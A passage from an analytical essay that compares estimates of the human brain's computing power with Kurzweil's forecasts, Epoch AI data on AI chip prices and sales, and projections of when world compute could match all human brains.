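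| The detailed neuron itself (very rough) | 10¹³ | 10²⁴ |

The seven-layer network comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron with millisecond precision. Small networks failed, but when the researchers removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from how these receptors behave in the dendrites.

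The result does not show that a neuron is as capable as a seven-layer network, just as needing a supercomputer to predict a hurricane does not show that the hurricane can do what the supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be sufficient, and they proposed testing whether a single neuron could be taught to recognize handwritten digits, as a network of that size can. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

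Dario Amodei, another adviser to the project, argued that the shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can add. If a neuron sums 1,000 inputs at one operation each and then applies a threshold-like function that takes ten operations, it uses 1,010 in total. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each of which sums its hundred inputs and applies the function before the cell body combines the results, the total rises to 1,120. A branching tree cannot have more such branches than inputs, so under these assumptions the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

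However, the argument assumes that the model sums all the inputs at every step. If it processes only the spikes that arrive, as Carlsmith's estimate does, the original neuron needs much less computation. At one spike per second per synapse, only about one of its thousand inputs is active in a given millisecond. Adding a hundred branches that need updating every millisecond could then multiply the computation by a hundred or even a thousand. Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest uncertainty about what makes a neuron fire, but still guesses that the Hodgkin–Huxley model, at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, uses more computation than the brain's tasks require.

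### The brain's tasks or its biology?

The highest estimates are for a different task, whole brain emulation, which means simulating a brain in enough detail to reproduce how it works. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) gave a separate figure for each level of detail. Modelling the average activity of groups of neurons takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Simulating individual neurons and their spikes takes 10¹⁸, although Carlsmith points out that Sandberg and Bostrom's usual method seems to give a higher number. Adding the cell's chemistry, or metabolome, takes 10²⁵, and following the random behaviour of single molecules takes 10⁴³. Participants at a workshop on emulation, who were not a random sample of neuroscientists, leaned towards a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome.

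These figures therefore span 28 powers of ten mostly because they differ in how much of the biology the simulation has to include, not in what the brain achieves. For the claim that a machine will outthink humanity, the relevant target is performing the brain's tasks, such as reading a paper, finding a proof or writing a program. An emulation meant to preserve one person's memories and character would have to copy the brain more closely.

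Simulating more detail than a task requires can waste a great deal of computation. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100 chip, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks 10⁹ times per second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip's capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Estimates based on counting synapses could be too high for the same reason. Groups of thousands of neurons often vary together in only about ten independent ways, perhaps because the brain uses many unreliable cells to represent one quantity reliably. If so, a computer could store that quantity once instead of simulating every cell.

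A model can also be too simple to work at all. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations, and the main obstacle did not seem to be a lack of computing power.

Even a successful model of the brain would not show the minimum computing needed to match it. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying an existing one. If that bridge has 100,000 bricks, 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer. The same holds for the brain, which evolved under limits on space, energy and materials that computer designers do not share.

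### Energy, traffic and ten bits per second

Physics sets a rough upper limit on how much computing the brain can do. By Landauer's principle, the subject of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020), erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Sandberg (2016) got about 2 × 10²² because he used a lower minimum energy.

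Turning this into a limit on FLOP/s also requires assuming that a computer needs no more operations than the number of bits the brain erases. Carlsmith does not consider the method conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit. If he is right, the estimates of 10²⁵ and above are for simulating physics on a computer, and most of that computing contributes nothing to thought.

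AI Impacts instead used communication, estimating that the brain passes between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ messages per second along its connections. It found that a small set of computers passed about 1.7 billion such messages for every trillion floating-point operations. If brains have the same ratio, one brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But a brain has so many connections that it may communicate far more per calculation than a computer does, in which case the method overstates its computing.

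Estimates of the information in human behaviour are much smaller. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that various kinds of human movement carry about 10 to 40 bits per second, and Meister and Jieyu Zheng have since estimated about 10 for human behaviour as a whole. A bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so ten bits per second amounts to picking one of 1,024 equally likely actions every second. This is fifteen powers of ten below Kurzweil's 10¹⁶, but his figure counts the brain's calculations rather than the information in behaviour.

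The two figures measure different things. Ten bits per second is a rate of information output, and a short output can take a lot of computation to produce. A chess player who picks one of 32 legal moves conveys five bits. Deep Blue, at the speed Moravec gives, would execute about 5 × 10¹⁴ instructions in three minutes spent choosing that move. Carlsmith's more extreme example is a number about 800 bits long whose prime factors took roughly 900 years of processor time to find.

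Some of the experts he consulted still saw limited inputs and outputs as a hint that neurons do something fairly simple. That could be right, since brains rarely do tasks like factoring large numbers, which take a lot of computation even though the input and output are short. But nobody has worked out how to convert a rate in bits into a number of operations, so the ten bits per second cannot yet replace any of the other estimates.

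### From one brain to all of them

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He thinks there is a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. These are his personal probabilities. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low figures. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy, which real machines often cannot do.

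Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ is ten times Carlsmith's central figure, but it is defensible because it falls within Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. That range is wide, with about 13 doublings between its ends.

The population figure hardly matters by comparison. Replacing Kurzweil's ten billion with today's 8.2 billion or so lowers the total by about 18%. The table multiplies each estimate by 8.2 billion, which assumes that the computing power of brains can be added together like that of processors.

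| Source and method | One brain, operations per second | 8.2 billion brains |
|---|---|---|
| *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec's retina figure scaled up by neuron count | 10¹³ | 8 × 10²² |
| Moravec, retina scaled up by size | 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10²³ |
| Carlsmith, low end of the range from counting signals | 10¹³ | 8 × 10²² |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Carlsmith, high end of the range from counting signals | 10¹⁷ | 8 × 10²⁶ |
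| Kurzweil, brain regions scaled up | 10¹⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Kurzweil, every connection simulated | 10¹⁹ | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| AI Impacts, communication | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 8 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Recent retina networks, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 8 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁹ |
| Landauer limit at 20 watts, in bits erased | 7 × 10²¹ | 6 × 10³¹ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10²⁷ |
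| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | 8 × 10³⁴ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, single molecules | 10⁴³ | 8 × 10⁵² |

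## Has the price of computing followed the predicted curve?

Computing has become much cheaper since 2005, but its price has fallen far more slowly than Kurzweil's formula predicts. For 2023, the formula predicts that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for one brain. The best machine in his later data delivered about an eightieth of that per $1,000. The average AI chip sold at the end of 2025 delivered less than a thousandth of what the formula predicts for that date.

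### Kurzweil's own data

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil charts the best computing speed that a dollar could buy from 1939 to 2023, in constant 2023 dollars. The table behind the chart runs from Konrad Zuse's Z2 to Google's TPU v5e, a machine-learning chip, according to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay published on the twentieth anniversary of his earlier book. The essay puts the 2023 record at about a hundredth of the prediction.

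Kurzweil gave a more exact figure in a TED talk. Notes on the talk, headed *in the past 85 years, computing power has increased by 75 quadrillion*, record 130 billion calculations per second per dollar for the Google machine and half a trillion for a newer Nvidia chip. At the first rate, $1,000 bought 1.3 × 10¹⁴ cps in 2023, about 80 times less than the formula's value. The Nvidia chip raised this to 5 × 10¹⁴, but by mid-2024 the formula's value was 3.4 × 10¹⁶, still almost 70 times higher.

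These are personal notes. Their recent figures look sound, but their starting value for 1939 seems to have an extra zero. Dividing half a trillion by the 75-quadrillion-fold gain in the heading gives about 0.0000067 calculations per second per dollar for 1939. The New Republic's *The Prophet* puts the gain at 20 quadrillion, and dividing 130 billion by that gives almost the same starting value.

Most of the shortfall has built up since 2005. Under the formula, a dollar's computing power should have grown about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, but Kurzweil reports that it grew 11,200-fold. Inflation can't explain the difference, because a dollar in 2001, when he published the formula, bought less than twice as much as one in 2023.

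An 11,200-fold gain in eighteen years means a doubling every sixteen months, which is also the pace Kurzweil gives in the 2024 book. In his formula, however, the doubling time falls to eleven months by 2023. If the record kept doubling every sixteen months, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁹ cps in 2045 and would not buy 10²⁶ until about 2076. *Halfway to the Singularity* also gives 10¹⁹ as the most that $1,000 might buy in 2045, but gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ as much more likely. That range seems too pessimistic, because growth would have to slow to between 10 and 22 percent a year, and recent growth has been faster.

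### What the average AI chip delivers

The best recent price data come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, its researchers divided the total peak speed of the AI chips sold, across 24 models, by what buyers paid in constant 2025 dollars. This average is weighted by spending, so it mostly reflects Nvidia's expensive chips.

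Epoch measures speed in bit-operations per second. A chip can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and shorter numbers are less precise but need less circuitry, so the chip gets through more of them per second. To compare chips that use different formats, Epoch multiplies the operations by the number of bits in each. Getting from there to Kurzweil's $1,000 machine takes a little arithmetic:

1. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second.
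2. A 16-bit operation counts as 16 bit-operations, so a dollar bought about 9 × 10¹⁰ of these per second.
3. A thousand dollars therefore bought about 9 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations per second.
4. For the same date, Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁷, or about 1,250 times as much.

At the start of 2023, the average chip fell short of the formula's prediction by a factor of only about 300. The gap has quadrupled since then because chips improved 2.5-fold while the prediction rose tenfold. The main text of the 2005 book makes a less demanding prediction, since its chart shows $1,000 buying the computing power of a human brain in 2025 instead of 2023. The average chip falls short of that prediction by a factor of about 110.

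Kurzweil never specified how many bits a calculation involves, so sixteen is a choice. It is a common format in AI work, but many AI models also run on 8-bit numbers. Nor did he mean the average chip. His charts show the best machine of each period, and the best in Epoch's data is Google's TPU v6e, at 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. Here is the shortfall at the end of 2025 on each way of counting:

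| What counts as one calculation | $1,000 of average chips | Shortfall | $1,000 of TPU v6e | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | 9 × 10¹³ | 1,250-fold | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 490-fold |
| One 8-bit operation | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 630-fold | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 240-fold |
| One bit-operation | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 80-fold | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | 30-fold |

The last row is very generous to the forecast, because handling a single bit counts as a full calculation, yet the best chip still falls short by a factor of 30. The comparison is also generous because AI chips are special-purpose hardware, which Kurzweil expected to perform a thousand times better than his basic curve.

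### List prices and peak speeds

These figures also overstate the computing power that $1,000 would actually buy. An H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated sales in 2023 and 2024, cost about $26,000 in 2025, so $1,000 pays for about a twenty-sixth of one. Epoch's prices cover the chip's card or module but not the server around it, whereas many of the older machines on Kurzweil's chart were complete computers. Epoch's prices also exclude electricity and cooling, as does Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025).

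By Epoch's figures, the TPU delivers two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but some of that advantage comes from a difference in accounting. Epoch prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while an outside buyer would have to pay Google's margin too. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch uses the price to the customer, which includes Nvidia's large margin. When the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis ran AI models with 8-bit numbers, TPUs delivered up to 50 percent more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. With 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's chips kept the lead. These tests don't isolate the effect of the accounting, since the chips and prices differ from Epoch's, but they show how much a ranking can depend on such choices.

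Peak speed is the theoretical maximum on a manufacturer's data sheet. A processor reaches it only if memory delivers data fast enough. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* reports that computing speed doubles every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reach the processor, doubles every 4.1 years. If that continues, a growing share of peak speed will go unused.

Some evidence points the other way. Epoch has since built an index of how well chips run finished AI models, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (2026) reports that the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. For that kind of work, the newer hardware was improving faster than its peak speed suggests, but an extra factor of 1.8 closes little of a gap of several hundredfold.

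### Extending the line to 2045

Epoch AI's best fit for the growth in performance per dollar since 2023 is 49 percent a year, a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) still lists that rate. The dates in the last three rows of this table simply extend these rates from the end of 2025, using 16-bit operations, and are not a forecast.

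| Starting point and growth | $1,000 buys at the start of 2045 | One brain for $1,000 | All human brains for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2023 | 2049 |
| Kurzweil's 2023 record, doubling every 16 months | about 10¹⁹ | 2031 | 2076 |
| Average AI chip, 66 percent a year | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2035 | 2080 |
| Average AI chip, 49 percent a year | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2037 | 2095 |
| Average AI chip, 36 percent a year | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 2041 | 2116 |

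If performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year, a $1,000 machine in 2045 will have the computing power of about 17 human brains, using Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's capacity. That is some 600 million times too slow to match humanity. To reach the required 10²⁶ calculations per second by the start of 2045, performance per dollar would have to more than quadruple every year for nineteen years.

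Starting with a better chip barely changes the date. If we begin with the TPU v6e and count 8-bit operations, $1,000 of computing matches all human brains in 2091 instead of 2095. Even if we count each bit-operation as a calculation, the date is 2086. Each tenfold change in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by almost six years, so with Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the date for the average chip is 2089.

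Three years of sales are a weak basis for a seventy-year trend line, and the confidence interval covers only the scatter in those three years. Performance per dollar rose by 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The estimated pace therefore depends heavily on the period measured, ranging from almost no progress before mid-2024 to nearly Kurzweil's rate afterward.

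A longer comparison happens to give the same rate as the fit, 49 percent a year. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times the launch price of the P100, its 2016 data-centre chip, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective after nine years.

### Earlier measurements

Computing is getting cheaper about as fast as it did on average from 1940 to 2002. In *The Progress of Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computer power, in constant dollars or relative to wages, grew by close to 50 percent a year over that period. In the whole century before the Second World War, he found an improvement of perhaps a factor of ten. But the predicted acceleration hasn't happened, and the date of 2045 depends on it.

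Growth has varied widely around the average. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) breaks down an earlier version of Nordhaus's estimates, in which price-performance grew by less than 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and by around 80 percent a year from 1980 to about 2000. At 80 percent a year, price-performance doubles every 14 months, which is also the doubling time that Kurzweil's formula gives for 2000. He therefore seems to have measured the trend near the end of an unusually fast period and projected that growth would get faster still.

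Growth in computing power per dollar soon slowed instead. AI Impacts (2017) collected peak speeds and launch prices for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once and had become the cheapest source of computing. From about 2011 to 2017, their performance per dollar grew 15 to 26 percent a year, a rate at which a tenfold gain takes 10 to 16 years. Over the previous quarter-century, a tenfold gain had taken about four years. Benchmark scores, which measure a chip's actual performance, pointed to the same slowdown, with performance per dollar doubling every 3.7 years.

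Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, set out to extend Nordhaus's series to 2022. For ordinary processors (CPUs), they matched industry benchmark scores to release prices. For GPUs, they used 32-bit peak speeds. They report their results as logarithms, which convert to these yearly gains in performance per dollar:

| Period | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 57% | no data |
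| 2005–2015 | 23% | 39% (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 21% |

The CPU figures average four benchmarks. On one of them, which measures the speed of a single task with decimal numbers, computing became more expensive after 2015. Without that benchmark, CPUs still improved by only about 9 percent a year. Much of the early slowdown happened because chips reached limits on heat. Until around 2004, engineers could fit more, smaller transistors into the same area without using more power. When that stopped working, clock speeds stalled.

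Adding processing cores sustained the improvement for work that can be split into parallel tasks. GPUs have many more cores, which is why they did better in both later periods. But their improvement also slowed after 2015, and the 49 percent rate Epoch reports since 2023 is a recovery from that low rate.

Some of the recovery may come from the number format. Both AI Impacts and Coyle and Hampton counted 32-bit operations, but designers have since devoted more of each chip to shorter numbers. AI Impacts found that 64-bit performance per dollar had not improved in five years, and its researchers guessed that manufacturers were already sacrificing it for 32-bit speed. Coyle and Hampton used 32-bit figures because they thought the trends were similar across formats. If so, the choice matters less. Either way, 32-bit figures understate what a modern chip does for AI, and counting a 4-bit operation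 as equal to a 32-bit one overstates how much cheaper computing has become.

### The defence of the long-run chart

Kurzweil's defenders have added newer machines to his chart, and they argue that the trend has held for more than 120 years. In their view, a measurement over five or ten years captures only one technology, such as the CPU or the GPU. Each technology improves slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off, but another takes over before the overall trend stalls. They say the combined growth over a century is faster than exponential, so anyone who extended a plain exponential from the latest decade would have repeatedly guessed too low.

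This is partly right. Growth did pick up in the 1980s after two slow decades, and buyers who moved from CPUs to GPUs avoided most of the stagnation after 2015. A chart of CPUs alone would not show the gains from that move. Custom AI chips may now be replacing GPUs in the same way.

The chart's scale makes a large error easy to miss. One updated version covers about 21 powers of ten, with a gridline for every factor of 100. A machine that is a hundred times slower than predicted sits one gridline too low, which looks like ordinary scatter. At 49 percent growth a year, that gridline represents more than eleven years of progress. One defence of the trend uses AMD's RX 7600, a $270 graphics card from 2023, as proof that the trend continues. The card's peak is about 21.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or 8 × 10¹³ per $1,000. That is about 130 times lower than the value given by Kurzweil's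 formula, though the point may look close to the plotted band.

Whether growth looks faster than exponential depends on where the chart begins. If it starts around 1900, slow growth in the decades before the electronic computer makes the whole curve bend upward, but most of that bend disappears if it starts in 1939. Kurzweil starts his 2024 chart in 1939 to keep the machines comparable, and describes the result as "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth. The 20-quadrillion-fold gain since 1939 is about one doubling every 19 months. At that pace, the $1,000 machine would match humanity's combined brainpower in the mid-2080s.

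Charting only the best machine is reasonable for a forecast about what $1,000 can buy, since a sensible buyer won't choose an average chip. But it biases the curve upward, because errors in price or speed that make a machine look too good are more likely to set records. AI Impacts had this problem with GPU benchmarks, where the highest scores per dollar appeared and vanished from year to year, so it used the 95th percentile of the listed chips instead of the top one. The price of the TPU v5e, the latest entry in Kurzweil's table, has to be estimated because Google rented the chip out rather than selling it.

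The measured growth rate depends on the unit, even when the data come from the same collection of machines. Sandberg and Bostrom, whose measurements AI Impacts also reviewed, found that instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, or 51 percent a year. Floating-point operations per second per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years, or 35 percent a year. Over seventy years, the first rate would multiply computing per dollar by 10^12.5 and the second by about 10^9.

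The defenders' case makes a prediction that can be tested over the next few years. One defender expected performance per dollar to rise about a thousandfold between 2023 and 2030 if the accelerating trend held, compared with about tenfold on a plain exponential. Kurzweil's own formula requires a 260-fold rise between the start of 2023 and the start of 2030. By the end of 2025, the average AI chip's performance per dollar had risen 2.5-fold, so matching the formula would require another hundredfold rise in four years, or more than a tripling every year.

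## When could all the world's machines together match all human brains?

The world's AI chips could together perform as many calculations per second as all human brains in the 2030s. If spending on the chips stopped growing, they would probably not do so until about 2040 or later. Either way, this would happen decades before $1,000 buys that much computing on the same price trend, because the total also depends on how much people spend.

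### The world's computers before AI chips

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, 2011) tracks 60 analogue and digital technologies from 1986 to 2007 and estimates that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2007. At Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second per brain, that equals 640 human brains.

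In a passage that Mother Jones (2011) quoted, Hilbert and López described the machines' 2007 total as roughly comparable to the maximum number of nerve impulses in just one human brain, 10¹⁷ per second. The total is actually 64 times that number. An impulse is also a poor match for an instruction, because it can reach thousands of synapses and have a separate effect at each. But whether the total equals 64 brains or 640, it is negligible next to the billions of people alive in 2007.

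General-purpose capacity had grown 58 percent a year. Extending that rate from 2007 gives 8.2 × 10²⁴ instructions per second in about 2038, enough to match the brains of today's population at Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ per brain, and Kurzweil's figure of 10²⁶ in about 2043. Plain exponential growth, without any theory of acceleration, therefore gives a date close to 2045, but for all the world's computers together rather than for a $1,000 machine.

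*Halfway to the Singularity* uses a much steeper trend from the same research. Capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007. If this acceleration continued, capacity would reach about 10³⁵ operations per second by the mid-2040s, the figure in Kurzweil's billionfold claim. The three factors multiply to about 440,000, while growth of 58 percent a year over the same period gives only 15,000, so the steeper trend presumably includes special-purpose chips. The essay is sceptical of extending a trend from 1986–2007 to 2045. Capacity was already doubling every year between 2000 and 2007, and its growth would have to keep speeding up for almost four more decades.

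### Counting the AI chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives a narrower count, since it covers only dedicated AI chips. It estimates sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It then converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. Most of the estimates have 90 percent intervals spanning a factor of about two. The count understates total computing capacity because it leaves out smaller makers of AI chips and the world's phones and laptops.

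An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. That matches one brain by Carlsmith's central estimate, so the number of H100-equivalents is also the number of brains they match in computing power. Kurzweil's estimate is equivalent to ten H100s per brain.

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but some had not yet been installed. If chips are installed three months after sale, about 16 million were running, and if it takes six months, about 12 million. With 16 million running, the world had about one brain's worth of AI hardware for every 500 people. On Kurzweil's figures, that hardware had about a six-thousandth of the combined capacity of all human brains.

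The stock tripled in 2025, but sales of new capacity are growing more slowly than they did at the start of the boom. Epoch AI estimated that sales grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. By October 2026, its *Data Insights* put growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year, a doubling every nine months, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Growth may have slowed further during 2026. Epoch AI finds some evidence of this, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia's accounts to the end of July did not yet include sales of its new Rubin chips. There was no such lull for Google's chips, whose supplier, Broadcom, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

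### From current sales to 10²⁶

The calculation starts with what buyers spent at the end of 2025:

1. In the last quarter of 2025, they spent about $60 billion on the chips in Epoch AI's price data.
2. A dollar bought about 9 × 10¹⁰ 16-bit operations per second, so the quarter's chips added about 5 × 10²¹.
3. Four such quarters would add about 2 × 10²² in a year.
4. That is about 1/400 of all human brains at Carlsmith's central estimate, and 1/5,000 of Kurzweil's 10²⁶.

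The crossing date then depends on growth, for which the table uses four assumptions. In the top two rows, performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year and chips run for five years (Epoch AI estimates three to six). In the bottom two, production and installed stock both grow at the rate shown, and the stock starts at 16 million H100-equivalents.

| Growth after 2025 | Year's production reaches 8.2 × 10²⁴ | Year's production reaches 10²⁶ | Stock reaches 8.2 × 10²⁴ | Stock reaches 10²⁶ |
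|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip spending stays at $240 billion a year | 2041 | 2047 | 2039 | 2045 |
| Chip spending rises to $1 trillion a year by 2030, then stays there | 2037 | 2043 | 2035 | 2041 |
| Capacity grows 2.5-fold a year | 2032 | 2035 | 2032 | 2035 |
| Capacity triples every year | 2031 | 2033 | 2031 | 2033 |

With flat spending, the chips made in the last five years have about 2.2 times the capacity that factories add in a year at the current rate, so the stock reaches each target two years earlier than a year's production does. With 2.5-fold annual growth, more than half of the stock is less than a year old, and the two dates are almost the same.

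Flat spending is a cautious assumption, and spending in 2026 has probably already exceeded it. The dates based on this assumption are also the most sensitive to the price trend. Epoch's confidence interval for that trend is 36 to 66 percent a year, which means a year's production would reach 10²⁶ sometime between 2042 and 2053.

Carlsmith's range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per brain. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a single year's production would match all human brains in 2027 at the low end of that range and in 2037 at the high end. With flat spending, the dates would be 2029 and 2052.

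These are peak speeds, and chips often run slower. If chips average half their peak speed, the dates come nine months later at 2.5-fold growth and 1.7 years later with flat spending.

At the current growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the world's installed computing stock would have about a fifth of humanity's computing power by the end of 2030, using Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. To match all of it by then, the stock would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, or the brain estimate would have to be lower.

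### Why the total is ahead of the cheap machine

Kurzweil assumed in his parity claim that yearly spending on computation would reach $1 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach that annual rate in 2026, so his spending forecast was cautious, as he had claimed. Chips are only part of this spending. In Epoch's price data, they accounted for about $196 billion in 2025, five times as much as in 2023 after adjusting for inflation.

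The price of computing delays parity. Kurzweil's forecast required $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s, but if the computing a dollar buys grows 49 percent a year, $1,000 will not buy that much until 2043. If the world is spending $1 trillion a year on chips by then, that year's production will match his figure of 10²⁶ cps. This is about a decade later than he predicted. It happens to fall close to 2045, but he gave that date for the Singularity, a much larger event.

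The billionfold claim is much less plausible. At the start of 2045, one year's machines on the trillion-dollar budget would have only 1.7 times the power of all human brains. Even if faster spending made production grow 2.5-fold every year until 2045, production would still be more than 100,000 times too small to meet the claim.

The price trend also explains why the $1,000 machine comes so much later. Once a trillion dollars buys as much computing power as all human brains combined, the price still has to fall a billionfold to reach $1,000. Kurzweil allowed little more than a decade for this, but if computing power per dollar grows 49 percent a year, it takes 52 years, from 2043 to 2095.

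### Can the world pay for it?

At the measured price trend, capacity can grow 2.5-fold a year only if spending grows by about 68 percent a year. Chips alone would then cost about $7 trillion in 2032, when production would match all human brains at Carlsmith's estimate, and about $28 trillion in 2035, when production would reach Kurzweil's 10²⁶. Epoch puts $1 trillion at almost 1 percent of the world's yearly output, so $28 trillion would be about a quarter of what the world now produces in a year.

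The largest cloud companies can fund little more of such growth from their own income, because their capital spending already takes up most of their operating profits. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, this spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Once it does, they have to draw on savings, borrow or find outside investors.

Epoch AI argues that compute can keep growing at the pace of the leading AI companies only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. The 2035 date is therefore partly circular, because it assumes that AI will already be productive enough to pay for a build-out on that scale, although the calculation counts only hardware. If AI doesn't pay for it, the trillion-dollar row is a better guide, and even that requires chip spending to quadruple from its rate at the end of 2025.

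If spending slowed, the total would still rise, because factories would add new chips each year and each dollar would buy more computing than before. If spending fell, even the dates that assume flat spending would be too early, unless computing prices dropped faster.

### Electricity

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so all human brains together use about 160 gigawatts (GW). Chips need far more power to do the same number of calculations. Nvidia's B300 chip is rated at 1,400 watts and counts as about 2.5 H100s in Epoch AI's data. A data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also use electricity. One H100-equivalent, which matches one brain on Carlsmith's estimate, therefore needs about 1.1 kilowatts, or 55 times as much power as the brain.

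Powering 8.2 billion H100-equivalents at that efficiency would take about 9,000 GW. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), 1.9 GW is enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes, so 9,000 GW would be enough for about seven billion.

Efficiency is improving, but more slowly than capacity is growing. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), performance per watt rises 1.34-fold a year, while the power needs of the leading systems double every year. If efficiency keeps improving at that rate, chips made in 2032 would need about 1,300 GW to match humanity's computing power, while chips made in 2041 would need only about 110 GW.

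For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the AI chips sold by early 2026 would draw more than 10 GW before overheads. With overheads, they would draw more than 20 GW. Epoch AI compares AI's total demand with that of New York state. Reaching 1,300 GW by 2032 would mean building enough power supply for dozens of states like New York in about six years.

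The *Compute Forecast* published with AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, with $1 trillion in yearly data-centre spending and 62 GW of power. Growth of 2.5-fold a year from 16 million at the end of 2025 would give the same total. On Carlsmith's estimate, that would match only slightly more than 1 percent of humanity's combined brainpower.

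### Chip supply

Adding computing power takes chips as well as money and electricity, and one company in Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. An AI chip also needs stacks of very fast memory and specialized packaging that joins them to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of both in 2025.

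While AI chips used a small share of these parts, their designers could expand production by outbidding other customers. Now that the chips use more than 90 percent, almost all further growth has to come from new factories or from designs that get more computing out of each part. The shortage has already affected buyers. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 percent that year, even though newer chips were delivering more peak speed per dollar of purchase price.

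### Could one organization do it?

The popular forecast is about a single machine, and the nearest equivalent is the computing capacity of one AI company. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, spread over many data centres. Its capacity had quadrupled in each of the previous two years. If that growth continued, OpenAI alone would match all human brains in early 2032, on Carlsmith's estimate.

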